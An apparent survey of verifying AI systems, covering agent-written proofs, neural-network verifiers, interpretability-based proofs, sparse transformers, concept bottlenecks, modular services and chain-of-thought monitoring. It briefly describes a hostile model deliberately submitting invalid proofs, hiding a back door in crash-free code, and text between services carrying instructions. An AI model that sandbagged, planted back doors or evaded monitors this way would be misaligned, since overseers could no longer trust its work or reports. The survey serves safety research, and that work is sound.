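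A good specification can make the same kind of agent useful. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and a change could stay only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though other libraries were faster still. A program that returns every file unchanged would also satisfy the proven property, so benchmarks had to measure speed and compression separately.

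### When the proof is about something else

A proof can also fail to apply to the program people run. Tolmach and Klaus point out that when a language model reads a program and describes it in a formal language, the description is only the model's interpretation. They cite a test in which Claude had to describe how Etcd, a system for sharing data between computers, implements a method called Raft, but essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

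They recommend translating the code by fixed rules instead, as the work on compiled programs does with its mathematical models of processors. An easier safeguard is to run the program and its formal description on the same inputs and compare the results. The Anthropic project made a similar comparison for another piece of its work, an interpreter for part of Python, which comes with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. According to OpenNET, the interpreter and standard Python gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining differences were known edge cases. Proof can show that the interpreter matches the formal description, but the evidence that the description matches Python comes from testing.

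Translating a requirement from ordinary language brings a similar risk. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` restricts *x* to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so 3ˣ can be 1, 3, 9 and so on, but never 5. Any statement about every *x* with 3ˣ = 5 is therefore automatically true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Another cited study found that 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Using a second language model as a reviewer helps only partly. When language models wrote specifications for Verus, the models judging them missed a quarter of the failures.

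For this reason, several teams let agents write proofs freely but control the specifications themselves. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents could freely change intermediate statements, since these do not affect the final theorem's statement. They needed approval to change the hardware design or its specification, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) followed the same rule through 1,595 agent sessions on parts of a compression library.

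People can still have a lot to review. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor rules. That is only 0.4% of the proof's length, but a mistake there could make the whole result meaningless. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* predicts that automatic checking will eliminate human code review. Eliminating it would be safe only if the specification covered everything a reviewer would have looked for.

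### Which work has checkable outputs

Checking works best when a specification is much shorter than the work it describes and leaves little choice about the result, as with mathematical proofs, sorting, compression and much of cryptography. Under the complete specification for sorting, even a hostile model could affect only how long the sorting took, not the result. A specification that only rules out crashes gives the model far more freedom, because code that never crashes can still contain a deliberate back door. A checker also cannot make a model try to solve a problem. The model could deliberately submit only invalid proofs, and its overseers might conclude that the problem was too hard.

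Most software has some requirements that a program can check and some that it can't. A bank can require that no transfer lose money and that no customer pay twice, and a model can prove that its code meets both requirements, but nobody has a formula that determines whether customers will find the payment screen confusing.

A program can check only parts of a piece of advice. It can confirm that a mortgage calculation is right and that a cited law exists. Whether a person should take the mortgage depends on what they want from life and what happens to their income. People could write some of this down, but they would have to guess the rest, and a proof that the advice is good would be useless to them if it relied on a wrong guess.

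Whether a strategy succeeds depends on how other people respond. A program can check that a company's plan stays within its budget, but proving that the plan will succeed would require a reliable mathematical description of competitors and customers.

Persuasive writing is even harder to check, because it works by changing what a reader believes. A fundraising letter can contain only true sentences and still mislead by what it omits. People could rate such letters, but a letter may influence its raters as it would any other reader, so their approval may only indicate that it is persuasive, which a misleading letter can be too.

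## Networks whose properties can be proved from their weights

Instead of checking each output as it appears, a verifier can try to prove in advance that a network will only ever produce acceptable ones. The property usually has this form:

```
for every x in X:  f(x) is in S
```

Here *f* is the function the network computes, *X* is a region of inputs and *S* is the set of acceptable outputs. For a network that reads road signs, *X* might contain every image that differs slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and *S* every output in which "stop sign" gets the highest score. The verifier uses the network's weights to prove that *f* maps every input in *X* to an output in *S*.

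### Why the problem splits into cases

Most of this research concerns networks whose units add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then apply a function called ReLU to the sum. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network reduces to additions and multiplications by constants. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly determine whether any input in *X* leads outside *S*, provided both sets are defined by linear inequalities. But a unit's sum may be positive for some inputs in *X* and negative for others. With *n* such units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

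Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. To show that finding a violation can be hard, they turn a logical formula into a network. Suppose the inputs *p*, *q* and *r* are each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". A single ReLU can then compute "*p* or *q* or *r*":

```
1 - ReLU(1 - (p + q + r))
```

A clause gives 0 if all three of its inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. A network can represent a formula made of many such clauses by adding up their results. The total can reach the number of clauses only if some input makes every clause true, and nobody knows a method that always determines quickly whether such an input exists.

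Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the speeds and positions of two aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. The networks take up less than 3 MB and replace a 2 GB table. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still fail in an encounter they hadn't simulated.

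Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving one of the harder properties for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and attempts on four more networks ran out of time. Those 41 proofs needed 1.5 million splits in total, whereas 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases.

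Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-ranked advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex got an answer, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The specification hadn't allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, which means they may keep recommending a turn for a while.

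### Bounds worked by hand

Interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through a network layer by layer, is faster because it avoids splitting altogether. It gave Agarwal loose bounds, and a small example shows why. Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two units in each layer:

```
layer 1:  c = ReLU(a + b)    d = ReLU(a - b)
layer 2:  e = ReLU(c + d)    f = ReLU(c - d)
```

Suppose *a* lies between 3 and 4, *b* lies between 1 and 2, and the specification requires *e* to be at most 8.5. All the sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Then *e* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 2*a*, which is at most 8, so the property holds.

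Interval bound propagation doesn't produce this proof. It correctly calculates that *c* lies between 4 and 6, and *d* between 1 and 3. Adding these ranges puts *e* between 5 and 9, so the method cannot rule out a violation. But for *e* to equal 9, *c* would have to be 6, which requires *b* = 2, and *d* would have to be 3, which requires *b* = 1. The method keeps a separate range for each unit and loses the information that *c* and *d* depend on the same *b*.

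The error grows if further layers repeat the pattern, with one unit taking the sum of the previous two and the other their difference:

| Layer | Calculated range of the first unit | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 6 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 to 14 | 8 to 12 |
| 4 | 6 to 22 | 12 to 16 |

By the fourth layer, the calculated range is four times as wide as the true one. In a deep network, the calculated range can become too wide to prove anything.

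A verifier can reduce this looseness by passing along formulas instead of plain numbers. If it records *c* as *a* + *b* and *d* as *a* − *b*, then the *b* cancels when it adds them, leaving 2*a*. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier bounds its output between two straight lines. This brings back some looseness, but usually much less than passing along plain numbers does.

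The other remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller regions. If *b* lies between 1 and 1.5, then *c* is at most 5.5 and *d* at most 3, so *e* is at most 8.5. If *b* lies between 1.5 and 2, then *c* is at most 6 and *d* at most 2.5, so *e* is again at most 8.5. One cut is enough to prove the property. This method works well for networks with few inputs, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² regions. For images, verifiers usually split the cases of selected ReLU units instead.

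### How far verifiers had come by 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the following year there were thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

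Verifiers can now do a lot of routine work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that looked for counterexamples and then calculated bounds without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The ACAS Xu tasks, some of which originally took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each.

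The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 verification tasks range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing slight changes to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark consists of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Because transformers are hard to verify, the benchmark's designers used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual components. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

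Memory also limits verification, because standard tools need to hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts techniques for training large models so that several GPUs can share the work. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

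A proof depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. The competition's organisers eventually want every claimed proof to come with a certificate that a separate program can check. Even then, a proof might not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. An output that is just within the limit in the proof could fall outside it on the machine.

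### Training networks that are easier to verify

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions in a form whose properties even simple interval bounds can prove. But the known construction probably needs a network of exponential size, so developers need a practical way to find networks with tight bounds.

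Certified training is the most direct approach. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on example images. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each example, and adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within those bounds gives the right answer. This favours weights that produce tight bounds.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of networks trained with a recent version of this method. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. "Permitted change" is how far each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the classification. The last column gives the share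 of images for which α,β-CROWN returned no result within 1,000 seconds.

| Images | Network | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Good conventionally trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training for a change of 2 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and training for a change of 8 lowers it by nearly forty, even though a person would hardly notice either change to an image. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the design of the networks.

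The wide network may be more robust than the standard one. If all the images without a verdict were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. In this case the extra width improved ordinary accuracy but made the proofs harder to find.

Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than *K* times that distance. Suppose *K* is 1 for each of a classifier's scores, and "stop sign" leads the next class by 0.6. An input change smaller than 0.3 moves each score by less than 0.3, so the lead shrinks by less than 0.6 and the answer stays the same. Once *K* is known, checking any input this way takes a single run of the network.

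Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers is the usual way to get a limit for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, even if the network never amplifies anything that much. Developers can hold every layer's constant to 1, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such limits remove abilities that language models need. To copy a name from an earlier page, a transformer must direct nearly all its attention to one position, and a small difference in scores may have to determine which one. A low Lipschitz constant forces it to spread its attention more evenly. Distances between the vectors inside a network also don't correspond neatly to changes in a text, where replacing one word can reverse the meaning.

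Monotone networks avoid loose bounds in a different way. If no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower the output. Within a region, the output is therefore lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum, so running the network on those two points gives exact bounds. The bounds in the worked example were loose because the minus signs made one unit largest when *b* was high and another largest when *b* was low.

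This suits a credit model in which a higher income should never reduce the score, but not a model of a drug that helps at a moderate dose and harms at a high one. Developers can also leave the weights unconstrained and use a verifier to prove monotonicity after training. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests this on networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Such a proof compares two runs of the same network, as the definition of noninterference does for programs. Katz and colleagues had tried a similar comparison to prove robustness around every input at once, but it worked only for small networks because the verifier had to encode two copies of the network, doubling the number of ReLUs.

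Changing the architecture can remove the need to split cases. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. To prove that the output never exceeds 10, a verifier has to show, for each group, that no input makes all the group's functions exceed 10 at once. This takes one linear program per group, so the largest such networks in the competition, with 64 groups, need 64 linear programs instead of an exponential search. But all of them have only two inputs, and nobody has built a language model this way.

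### Shorter proofs from understanding the algorithm

The proofs described so far treat a network as a large calculation whose purpose is irrelevant. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing that algorithm makes it easier to prove things about the network. Their proofs cover the network's accuracy over all possible inputs instead of its stability near particular ones.

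They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from different random weights, so they could test whether a proof designed for one would work for the others. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a procedure that calculates a lower limit on accuracy from a network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that the limit is valid for any network of this design. They measured proof length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations the procedure needs.

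The simplest strategy is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64.

A shorter proof uses what the team learned about the algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. For the input 62, 62, 63, 62, the largest number receives about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the other three combined. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can concentrate on inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derive a limit for all other inputs.

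| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking these one by one | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

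Gross and colleagues also measured how much of the network each proof left unexplained, by counting the dimensions it treated as unknown. Running the network on every input leaves about a billion dimensions unexplained, while the proof based on three different numbers leaves about 16,000. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. They also found some evidence that, among short proofs, more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees.

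This makes compact proofs a possible test of explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two studies that proposed incompatible but apparently valid mechanisms for the same network. They consider compact proofs a promising way to judge such explanations. A proof based on a wrong explanation would still be sound, because its argument holds for any weights, but it would guarantee very little.

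The main obstacle is the part of a network in which no one can find a pattern. In these transformers, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of how attention depends on the numbers, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next. The remainder looks like noise and has almost no effect in practice, but a proof can't rely on noise cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 components each contribute an error of up to 0.1. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to around 3, but if we don't know how they combine, a proof has to allow for 100. One of the shorter strategies guaranteed 61% accuracy when it examined the leftover terms in some detail, and about 0.0003% when it used only a crude measure of their size. The problem gets worse with depth because each layer's errors pass into the next, much as the ranges widened in the worked example.

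### Attempts on language models

Two papers from 2026 combine proof with interpretability at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier finding that two of GPT-2's attention heads detect repeated names. In 60 sentences, they checked whether each head would keep attending most to the same word if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could prove this for one head in all 60 sentences but for the other in only one, although the published explanation gives both heads the same role.

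Even the permitted changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other sentence. The results for deeper layers depend on an error limit that the researchers estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. They call all their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled limit is weaker evidence than a proof.

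In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) simplified GPT-2 to make it easier to prove that the model chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani replaced the model's attention formula and activation function with simpler ones and removed the steps that rescale values between layers, which raised the average error in predicting text from 3.134 to 3.206. Somani then replaced the attention heads that mattered for the task with short programs. The resulting circuit, the part of the model that handles the quotation marks, has only three connections, and a solver proved that it chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proofs also show that any small change to the circuit's final internal values does not alter the choice.

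Somani could have confirmed the answers for 1,280 prompts by running them, so the proof of stability adds more than the proof of correctness. Neither proof applies to the original GPT-2 or to prompts outside the list. The circuit compares only the two quotation marks, so the full model might prefer some other token. For a very similar task with brackets, Somani found no small circuit that was always right, and an exact one needed all 144 attention heads.

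### Why stable outputs are far from honesty

The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to alignment concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when asked. The designers took questions that ask whether the speaker is a machine, generated paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the paraphrases of each question. A verifier has to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, recognises every point in the box as such a question.

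Verifiers can easily handle a network of this size, but the proof guarantees little about actual sentences. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is also unverified, and a chatbot that recognises the question could still claim to be human.

Better tools will probably extend such proofs to larger networks and wider regions, but they don't supply the missing specification. To prove that a model is honest, someone would have to define *X* and *S*. *X* might be every conversation up to a maximum length, but *S* can't be a list of honest sentences, because whether a sentence like "The bridge is safe" is honest or a lie depends on what the model has concluded about the bridge. The specification would therefore have to refer to the model's conclusions, and nobody knows a formula over a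 model's inputs or weights that identifies them. Gross and colleagues could calculate the right answer for every input, because finding the largest of four numbers is easy. Robustness proofs only compare a network's outputs with one another, so they don't need the right answer, but they would also hold for a model that tells the same lie however someone words the question.

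## Sparse, modular and legible systems

For properties that nobody can yet specify, such as honesty, developers can instead restrict how they build a system so that people can read what it is doing. This gives evidence about the system's behaviour, but not the guarantee that a proof would give. Someone who has traced how a model closes a quotation mark has good reason to expect it to close the next one correctly, but may have missed a part of the network that interferes in rare cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

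### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron takes input from many places and sends its output to many others. Neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping two weights out of six would change a small matrix like this:

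```
before:   0.9  -0.1   0.3        after:   0.9   0     0
          0.2  -0.7   0.1                 0    -0.7   0
```

Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the number allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Ordinary models are called dense.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the circuit behind each task, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. They found it by pruning:

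1. They give every node (a neuron or similar unit) a switch. A node that is switched off stays fixed at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input.
2. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, aiming for few errors on the task with as few nodes as possible.
3. They keep the smallest circuit that reaches a target error, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

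A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every node outside it switched off. It is necessary if the model fails at the task when only the circuit is switched off. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Suppose a model has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`. One of the published circuits does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer first computes two signals for each token:

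| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `print` | near zero | near zero |
| `("` | positive | positive |
| `hello` | near zero | near zero |

If the string had opened with `('`, the detector would still be positive but the type would be negative. In a later layer, an attention head at the last token attends to the opening quotation mark, because the detector is high there, and copies its type. The model then outputs `")` if the type is positive and `')` if it is negative.

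The circuit explains how the model closes strings in the task, but its parts may have other uses. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, and others did not.

Reading a second circuit revealed two faults that a tester who tried only short, tidy lists would have missed. The circuit determines whether a list should end in `]` or `]]` by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, one bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two brackets among 100 tokens give only 0.02, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.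 They also got the sparse model to add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting stray open brackets in a comment above it.

### What readable circuits cost

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions.

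Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. An H100, a GPU common in AI work, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of the loss, but they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has.

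Interpreting circuits by hand is also slow. The team took about a day on each one, even though it had chosen circuits that looked simple. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's announcement of the work (2025), pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Sparse models might still help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal values and those of a dense model at each layer. When they switched the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They suggest building a sparse model of this kind for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. Its circuits would be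 evidence about the dense model only as far as the translation is accurate.

A less demanding restriction may be to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but only the 8 most active can pass anything on. To measure how readable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each sampled neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance. For 14 of 15 prompts in a separate test, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in its prediction, and the median was 12.

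Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer with 8 active neurons needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to predict text equally well. They take this to suggest that very sparse models may not have to perform worse, though the estimate comes from tiny models and simple stories. Their restriction also doesn't limit which connections each neuron can have. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that removing weights is a straightforward way to ensure that few parts interact, but that it makes training require much more compute.

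### Circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can pass the test of sufficiency and still wrongly explain how the model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this task, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning is itself a kind of training, because it selects which nodes to switch off, and it can assemble a mechanism that the original model never used.

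Another of Drori's tests used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave circuits that got almost all of these prompts wrong. Someone who read one of those circuits would have got a clear but false account of how the model chooses the pronoun.

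Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, which requires that the result stay the same when an irrelevant node's value is replaced with any other value it takes in the training data. A reader of Drori's post proposed switching off randomly or adversarially chosen sets of nodes. This would catch more false explanations, though a proof would have to cover every permitted combination. Weights that are exactly zero should make such a proof easier, because even a compact proof has to account for many small weights but can ignore missing ones.

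### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain a model one task at a time, so they leave out tasks nobody thought to test. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether people can understand a single weight across all the text a model was trained on. They call a weight interpretable if a short rule correctly describes when it matters.

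To test a weight, they set it to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A language model looks at the places where the predictions changed most and writes up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the current token is `import` or `from`. The researchers then restore the weight only where the rule holds and calculate how much of the damage this repairs:

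```
recovery = (error without the weight - error with it restored where the rule holds)
           / (error without the weight - original error)
```

If removing the weight adds 10 units of error, and restoring it where the rule holds reduces the added error to 1, the recovery is 90%. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75%, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if the rule holds for no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, the rule "always" would pass for every weight.

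The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights whose rule also held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Type | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model from Drori | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model from Drori | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general language model | Dense | 0.4% |

On a looser test, the shares varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four models stayed in the same order. Some weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because rules based only on nearby tokens can't easily describe a state such as "inside an open quotation".

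Even a correct rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes. The method found no reliable rule for about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model. An overseer who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism would have to account for those weights too.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck specifies in advance what parts of a network represent, whereas all the work described so far leaves people to guess afterwards. The first part of the model turns the input into scores for a list of named concepts, and the second part receives only those scores. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, with models that graded knee X-rays and identified birds. A doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can correct it and see how the grade changes.

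Consider the lender who wants to know that a model makes no use of an applicant's ethnicity. The design would be:

```
application  ->  ten yes-or-no concepts  ->  decision
```

The concepts might include "has missed a payment" and "has a steady income". Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so a verifier can run the second part on every one. It could prove, for instance, that removing a missed payment never turns an approval into a refusal.

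That proof doesn't cover the first part, which could still use ethnicity to decide whether an income is "steady". The problem is worse if the concepts are scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The first part might learn to output 0.70 for applicants from one group and 0.71 for equally well-paid applicants from another, and the second part might learn to treat the two scores differently. Anyone reading the scores would see two people with fairly steady incomes. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this hidden signal, but the lender still has to test the first part on real applications to check that its answers are accurate.

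The model also can't use any concept that its designers left off the list. This may be acceptable for loans, but nobody can list everything that affects the next word of a conversation. Designers could add a second channel without named concepts to carry the remaining information. Information about ethnicity could then pass through that channel, so checking the named concepts would no longer cover everything that influences the decision.

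### When checked parts make a checked whole

Larger systems can also have parts with stated roles. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with broad goals. One service might write software, another test it and a third install it. If each has a narrow interface, people can inspect what passes between them and check each service separately.

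Checking the parts is enough when what one part guarantees is what the next part assumes. Suppose service A turns a manager's question into a database query, and service B runs it:

```
A:  for any question, the query only reads data
B:  for any query that only reads data, the database stays unchanged
```

Together these prove that no question can change the database, whatever goes on inside A. If A's guarantee were weaker than B's assumption, for example because A sometimes wrote queries that delete old records, both proofs would still be correct, but they would no longer show that the database can't change.

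Assumptions that nobody has written down cause trouble. Imagine two payment services that share an account holding $100. Each one checks the balance before it pays, and engineers have proved that neither service, running alone, can overdraw the account. Then both run at once:

1. The first service reads a balance of $100.
2. The second service reads a balance of $100.
3. The first pays $80, leaving $20.
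4. The second pays $80, leaving the account $60 overdrawn.

Each proof assumed that the balance would stay the same between the check and the payment, which was true only when a service ran alone. The engineers can fix this by combining the check and the payment into a single step that nothing can interrupt. Each service then keeps the balance at zero or above whenever it acts, so any number of services can act in any order without making the balance negative.

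Broader properties may have no such fix. For example, one service could propose plans, another could predict their results, and a third could carry out the plan with the best predicted result. None of them pursues a long-term goal alone, but connected in a loop they form an agent that does. Someone would have to examine the whole arrangement to rule this out.

Services built from language models tend to exchange ordinary text. This is a much wider interface than a form with fields for a customer number and an amount, because prose can carry instructions, false claims or secrets. That is one reason a guarantee that holds for one agent may not hold when several work together.

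### Keeping the reasoning in text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect opportunity, warns that it may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

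Written reasoning can act as a restriction because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most 100 rounds of computation in a row before it writes the next token. If a problem needs 1,000 rounds and has no shortcut, the model has to write intermediate results as text and read them back.

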